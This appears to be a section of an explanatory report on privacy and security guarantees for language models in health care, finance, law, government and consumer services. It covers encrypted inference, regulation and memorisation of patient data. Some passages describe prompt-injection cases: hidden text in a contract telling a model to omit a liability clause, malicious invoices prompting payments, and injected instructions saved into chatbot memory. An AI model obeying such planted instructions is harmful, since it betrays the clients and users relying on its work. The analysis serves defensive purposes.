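In *SoK*, a May 2026 review of 20 encrypted inference systems, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues estimated that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. At that ratio, an answer that normally takes one second would take nearly three hours. Only a fifth of the implementations ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted, so a hospital offered an "encrypted" model should ask whether any part of its prompt stays readable.

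### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multiparty computation hides a number by splitting it into random shares. Suppose the hospital wants to hide a 3 and a 4 from two servers, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. It sends the first server 58 and 71, and the second server 45 and 33. Each share alone could belong to any number, but 58 + 45 ends in 03 and 71 + 33 ends in 04.

To add the hidden numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The first gets 29 and the second 78, and their total ends in 07. Multiplying a hidden number by a weight that both servers know is just as simple, because each server can multiply its own share by that weight.

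Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder. The product $(58 + 45)(71 + 33)$ includes the term $58 \times 33$, and neither server holds both factors, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute it. Comparisons and other nonlinear steps need even more complex exchanges. As *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains, systems often use garbled circuits, a separate technique that uses more resources, for these steps and keep secret shares for the linear arithmetic.

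The hospital's privacy depends on the companies running the two servers not colluding. If they combine their shares, they can read everything, and so can an intruder who breaks into both servers. The hospital would therefore want two companies with separate owners, staff and systems. In another version, the hospital's own computer is one of the parties, so the hospital doesn't have to trust a second company, but its computer must take part throughout the calculation.

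Many of these systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system for language models, proves its security under that assumption and lets the servers learn the dimensions of the data. It must prepare key material for each run in advance.

### Trust, communication and speed

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, January 2026) compares these methods by a strict standard that allows only the client to read the prompt and the answer. Two of the survey's five authors work at Prem AI, which develops private AI systems. The figures for Bel-0, an encrypted model released in November, come from its maker.

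| | Fully homomorphic encryption | Secure multiparty computation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The user keeps the only key | At least one party refuses to collude |
| Communication | Encrypted prompt and answer, about 1.4 MB for 100 tokens in Bel-0 | Many rounds and large volumes of intermediate data |
| Speed with large models | 1.7 tokens a second in Bel-0 | Seconds to minutes per token |

The speed given for multiparty computation comes from Prem's *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a summary of the survey. Bel-0 now looks faster, at about 0.6 seconds per token, but it runs a fairly small model on eight NVIDIA B200 chips, so the two figures don't show which method is faster on equal hardware. Some systems combine the two methods, using homomorphic encryption for matrix products and multiparty computation for nonlinear steps.

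Andreoletti and colleagues recommend sealed hardware for large services today and treat fully homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026), a separate review, scored methods on performance, usefulness and how well their threat model fits real deployments. It found that no family of methods met more than two of the three criteria. Homomorphic encryption is clearly weakest on performance.

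### What the proof covers

A secure homomorphic encryption scheme hides a prompt's contents from the server that processes it. If the server receives an encryption of one of two prompts of equal length, chosen by a coin toss, no feasible computation lets it guess correctly which one was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. The security proof assumes that certain noisy equations are too hard to solve. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* sets its parameters at 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack on an ordinary computer would take about $2^{128}$ steps.

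The guarantee also requires that only the user has the secret key. Like sealed hardware, encryption doesn't hide a request's size or timing, and hiding where the request comes from requires a relay. The user has to trust the software on their own device, which handles the prompt before it is encrypted.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. The approximations can change the model's choices, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* reports that its encrypted model sometimes picked a different token from the ordinary one. A dishonest server could also run a model that needs less compute and return a valid encryption of its answer. If an attacker has poisoned the model, encryption doesn't stop the poisoned answer from reaching the clinician. As with sealed hardware, the provider's staff can't search prompts for misuse.

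### Bel-0 and its shared key

Belfort, a start-up that grew out of a cryptography group in Leuven, released Bel-0 as a research preview on 30 November 2026. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B under fully homomorphic encryption. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it generates about two tokens a second, with the first arriving within five seconds. De Poorter also calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. That claim is doubtful for research, because De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) had already run GPT-2 on encrypted input in *EncryptedLLM*. Bel-0's advance is that anyone can try it, and that it is fast enough for some overnight jobs.

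According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users of the public preview share one secret key, and the company has published the seed (the starting value) from which it generated that key. The announcement's claim that "only the user holds the key" is therefore not true of the preview. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can decrypt it, and Belfort could read all of them because its servers receive every encrypted prompt.

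The encryption scheme may be sound, but its proof assumes a secret key, and this key is public. A user can't detect the problem by using the preview, because the device encrypts the prompt and receives an encrypted answer whether or not anyone else has the key.

Belfort has users share the key to save storage. For every secret key, the server needs a set of evaluation keys, which let it compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it. Each set takes about 45 GB, so giving a thousand users their own keys would require about 45 TB. Belfort says that testers have already run Bel-0 with individual keys and that future releases will generate a separate key for each user or organisation on their own device.

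Belfort warns visitors to its demonstration page not to submit real sensitive data. But on the same page it invites them to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud" and offers laboratory results and family history as examples of sensitive questions to try. A clinician in a hurry could easily follow the invitation and miss the warning.

The hospital would meet the proof's main condition if it had its own key. It would have to upload the 45 GB of evaluation keys once, which takes about an hour at 100 megabits a second. If the whole hospital shared one key, any employee with the key who intercepted a colleague's encrypted prompt could read it.

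The preview would still be too limited for the hospital's assistant. It accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, or about 95 words, which is too short for many clinical notes, let alone a note with retrieved guidelines. It also keeps no history between questions. A 100-token answer takes about a minute. Belfort estimates that even with several users sharing a chip, a dollar would buy only about 2,800 tokens, so that answer would cost roughly four cents.

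A longer prompt limit would not solve the problem of retrieval. If the provider's software searches the record store, the provider may learn which patient the clinician is asking about before any encrypted computation begins. Yaluhin found no design that keeps the process confidential from question to answer. The hospital could keep the search away from the provider by searching its records on its own machines and encrypting the results with the question. It would then have to run that part of the service itself.

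## Gaps in health care, finance, law, government and consumer services

Regulators influence how much assurance a hospital, bank or government office needs before it uses a language model. None of the four official texts most relevant to the guarantees described so far requires a formal guarantee.

### Guidance, an opinion and a postponed law

NIST wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) for organisations that have to judge a vendor's claims. It arranges the factors to evaluate in a pyramid. Epsilon and the privacy unit are at the top, but they mean little if the software is faulty or the stored data is insecure. The guidance sets no maximum epsilon. NIST quotes Gary Howarth, a scientist who worked on it: "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

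*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, pairs each type of attack with countermeasures. According to the OECD's summary, it also assesses the limits of those countermeasures. Following the catalogue is voluntary.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators who enforce the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person in the training data, the chance of getting that person's data out of the model must be insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through queries. The regulator has to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model if doing so involves no personal data.

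The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s test applies to every person, so a model would fail it if an attack could identify even a few patients with certainty, however low the attack's average score. The EDPB also tells regulators that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The EDPB's opinion lists differential privacy as one example of a useful technique, but using it is neither required nor sufficient. The EDPB doesn't explain how to convert an epsilon into an "insignificant" chance, and no general conversion exists, because the chance also depends on what an attacker already knows.

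Regulators may accept weaker protection for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. Output filters offer less protection for a downloadable model, because they don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting data directly. If a developer can't show that its measures worked, the regulator may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

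Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A provider could offer a certificate as evidence, but the article doesn't require one.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that only summarises a clinician's email may not be high-risk, in which case Article 15 would never apply to it.

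### Health care: removing names and adding noise

The US health privacy law HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, as long as they don't know that the remaining text could identify the patient. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Once a record is de-identified, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts how the hospital uses it.

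De-identification changes the text of a note, whereas differential privacy limits how much the note can affect the trained model. A note that mentions a twin brother, a rare kidney disease and a motorcycle accident might pass the 18-item test, but a neighbour could still recognise the patient. Differential privacy would limit what the model revealed about that note, whatever details it contained. A hospital could sensibly use both.

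In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and tested how much patient data the models retained. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, which HIPAA covers. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found 98 cases of potentially sensitive details outside the standard definitions, including diagnoses, treatments and family relationships. Removing the identifiers that HIPAA lists would probably have left those details in place.

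Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model further trained on texts that included hospital records from MIMIC. Given 50 tokens from those records, it reproduced 50 consecutive tokens of the original 5.4% of the time, compared with 0.02% for the baseline, Llama 2. Me-LLaMA is larger, and larger models memorise more, but size is unlikely to explain a 270-fold difference.

Some memorised text is harmless. Of 400 memorised passages examined from a collection of clinical guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer. But a hospital can't rely on later training to remove harmful text, because up to 87% of the text memorised in the first stage of medical training remained after fine-tuning for a new task.

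Private fine-tuning would limit this kind of leak but make the model somewhat less accurate. No hospital seems to have published the epsilon and privacy unit of a model trained on its own notes, so it is hard to know whether any hospital uses the method. No adequate guarantee exists for false or misleading text in a single patient's record.

### Staged review in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Doctors check its work in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes them from the company's own announcement:

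| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 100 | two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | up to 500 | one physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | later patients | one physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalated case |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages differently, with one physician in the first, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

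Meeting these targets would provide statistical evidence, but from small samples. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%. In the third stage, if a mistake affected five patients with no reported side effect, there would be only about a 41% chance that the sample included any of them.

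The figures also depend on later patients resembling earlier ones. They don't cover a patient who lies on the questionnaire or alters the photographs to get a particular drug.

In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). About three months in, clinicians still had to authorise every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers found potential weaknesses when users behaved as attackers. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, which is weaker than a claim that they protect against attackers.

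In early data from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging for ordinary use. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The limit on what Nolla's system may prescribe could give stronger protection than the reviews. The company says the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. If ordinary software enforces that list outside the model, no input can make the system prescribe an opioid, although it could still choose an unsuitable cream. Neither news report describes a formal privacy guarantee for the face scans that patients submit.

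The pilot doesn't settle what federal law requires. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that agreeing to run a pilot does not mean endorsing the technology.

### Finance and law: records to keep and documents to distrust

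Financial firms often have to keep data that a customer wants deleted. US brokers, for example, must keep business communications for at least three years. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply when the law requires a firm to keep the data. That exception covers the archived message, but a firm would find it harder to argue that it needs a second copy in a model's weights. The simplest solution is to keep customer records out of training.

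A provider's promise to keep nothing can conflict with a customer's duty to keep records. If a broker has to preserve what an assistant wrote to a client, and the provider deletes it, the broker must keep its own log. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit must similarly preserve relevant documents that they might otherwise delete.

Lawyers also have to keep their clients' information confidential. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. Sealed hardware would address a different risk, that of the provider's staff reading the prompt.

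Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere added sealed hardware to its private hosting service in September at no extra charge. Each answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only at start-up, which matters because a start-up check would have missed the code that intruders ran at NEAR AI. Cohere planned to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors could check whether it logs or leaks data.

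Chrapek and colleagues found that speed was not a serious obstacle for smaller models. Running a whole retrieval system inside sealed processors, including the document search, added about 7% overhead. They also report that security requirements slow the adoption of language models in finance and health care. Sealed hardware addresses only some of a bank's concerns, because it doesn't stop an assistant from following malicious instructions in an invoice.

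Controls outside the model can block many of the payments that a malicious invoice might trigger, but in tests they also stopped agents from completing many ordinary banking tasks. An assistant that pays invoices has to take the amount and account number from a document somebody else wrote, so a strict rule against using untrusted data would prevent it from doing its job.

Law firms have a harder version of this problem because they routinely read documents from opponents. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to summarise 2,000 contracts that the other side handed over, and one contains hidden text telling the model to leave out a clause on liability. If the assistant has no tools, it can't send anything to the opponent, but it can still omit the clause. Voting among documents doesn't help, because the clause appears in only one contract. No formal method described so far guarantees that the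 summary includes the clause.

A firm must also keep each client's secrets from its other clients. Labels like those in FIDES could limit a memo based on two clients' files to people who may read both. Training one model on all the files is riskier. A firm with 300 clients would need over 300 times as much noise to protect all of a client's files together as a hospital would need to protect each of 100,000 patients, for the same epsilon and number of steps.

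Financial regulators rely on testing. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, certain financial firms must have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The firms don't have to publish the results, and no bank or law firm seems to have published a test of its own assistant against adaptive attackers. The tests on banking tasks come from AgentDojo's simulation, so they show how the defences behave but not how often real banks are attacked.

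### Government: contracts and isolated machines

Governments can set conditions when they buy a model. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Cloud services for federal agencies generally also need authorisation under FedRAMP, which assesses them against a standard list of security controls. Neither the memorandum nor FedRAMP requires a mathematical privacy bound or a robustness certificate.

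A ban on training protects against memorisation as long as the vendor complies. The ban doesn't hide prompts from the vendor while the model processes them, so agencies also look for separate hosting. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot that agencies can run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. This gives an agency more control over access and storage, but Microsoft still operates the hardware.

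For the most sensitive work, an agency can put the model on a network with no outside connection. The model then cannot send a document to an outsider, even if it follows an injected instruction. This protection depends on people keeping the network isolated. It fails if someone carries data out on a storage device or if a gateway copies approved files to another network.

An isolated network can still contain untrustworthy material. A tax office has to read letters from taxpayers, and an intelligence analyst may have to read captured documents whose authors wanted to mislead. A hidden instruction in one of these documents can distort a summary on an isolated machine just as it can in a public cloud. People with different clearances may also share the system, so it still needs access rules.

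Contractors make similar choices. Kerner cites reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work after Anthropic changed its data retention rules. A contractor that does this may have to do without one of the strongest models or wait for a version it can host itself.

Little public evidence shows how well government systems resist attack. Agencies often have good reason to keep detailed security assessments secret, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But outsiders then can't tell whether an assessment covered adaptive prompt injection or only ordinary network security.

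### Consumer services: private chats, children and memory

Consumer services have the best examples of formal privacy guarantees in real use, namely Google's Gboard models and Recorder statistics. Both need to capture only patterns that many people share.

Provable privacy is harder to achieve for private chat. WhatsApp's Private Processing relies on hardware isolation rather than a mathematical proof. Most chatbot users are protected only by the provider's policy on who may read their conversations and how long it keeps them.

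Children have extra legal protection. In the United States, services generally need a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13, and a 2025 amendment to the rules forbids them to keep that data indefinitely. Differential privacy can limit what a model reveals about a child's messages, but it doesn't remove the need for parental consent. A service also couldn't easily prove that it had removed a child's chats from a large model it had already trained.

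Checking ages can also conflict with privacy, because a service that treats children differently has to find out who is a child, perhaps by asking for an identity document or analysing conversations. Sealed hardware could run such a check and release only the result. There is still no guarantee that the check is accurate, or that the chatbot will refuse every harmful request a child rewords.

Many chatbots now keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. If a user mentions a pregnancy in March, the chatbot may take it into account in June. Differential privacy doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with a clinician's question about one patient. A sealed service that keeps nothing between sessions can offer memory only by storing the notes elsewhere, for example encrypted with a key that only the user's device holds.

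Memory also weakens protection against prompt injection. Suppose a chatbot reads a malicious web page and saves one of its instructions as a note about the user. The instruction could then affect a conversation weeks later. This would violate an assumption of Dongol's fence theorem, because a new session would restore the agent's tools and the memory would restore the untrusted text. To prevent this, the software would have to save the "untrusted" label with each note and reapply it in every later session.

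Deleting a chatbot's saved notes about a user is easier than removing training data, but the service also has to find anything it derived from those notes, such as a profile that still describes the user as pregnant. No public audit of a major chatbot's memory seems to test both deletion and injected notes.

### Missing methods and unused ones

Some of these gaps need new research, while others remain because organisations haven't adopted methods that already exist.

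| Gap | Where it matters most | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile document distorts its own summary | law, government, health care | no known guarantee |
| A user rewords a harmful request | consumer services | certificates cover only small or added changes |
| A provider can't prove it deleted someone's training data | consumer services, health care | no proven method for large models except retraining |
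| A model reveals facts about one client or patient | law, health care | small datasets need too much noise |
| Prompts must stay secret even if the hardware fails | finance, health care | encrypted inference is slow and limited to small models |
| The provider's staff can read prompts | all sectors | sealed hardware is available, but many services don't use it |
| An injected instruction triggers a tool call | finance, health care | limits exist, but they reduce usefulness and few vendors seem to use them |

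Organisations leave sealed hardware unused partly because of its price, but also because some providers prefer to keep prompts readable so that they can monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave misuse monitoring as the reason for its 30-day retention rule. According to Kerner, Nvidia reportedly responded by sending sensitive work to its own models.

Organisations can sometimes avoid a gap by changing the system's design. For example, a bank doesn't need a theorem about every possible payment if its assistant can only draft payments for a person to approve. The approver has to check the account number against a trusted record, because the draft may contain an attacker's number.

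The lack of published evidence makes the remaining risk hard to judge from outside. When a developer claims that a model is anonymous, the EDPB advises regulators to look for documents that set out the threat model, the tests and their results. For some models, regulators may therefore hold evidence that patients and customers never see.
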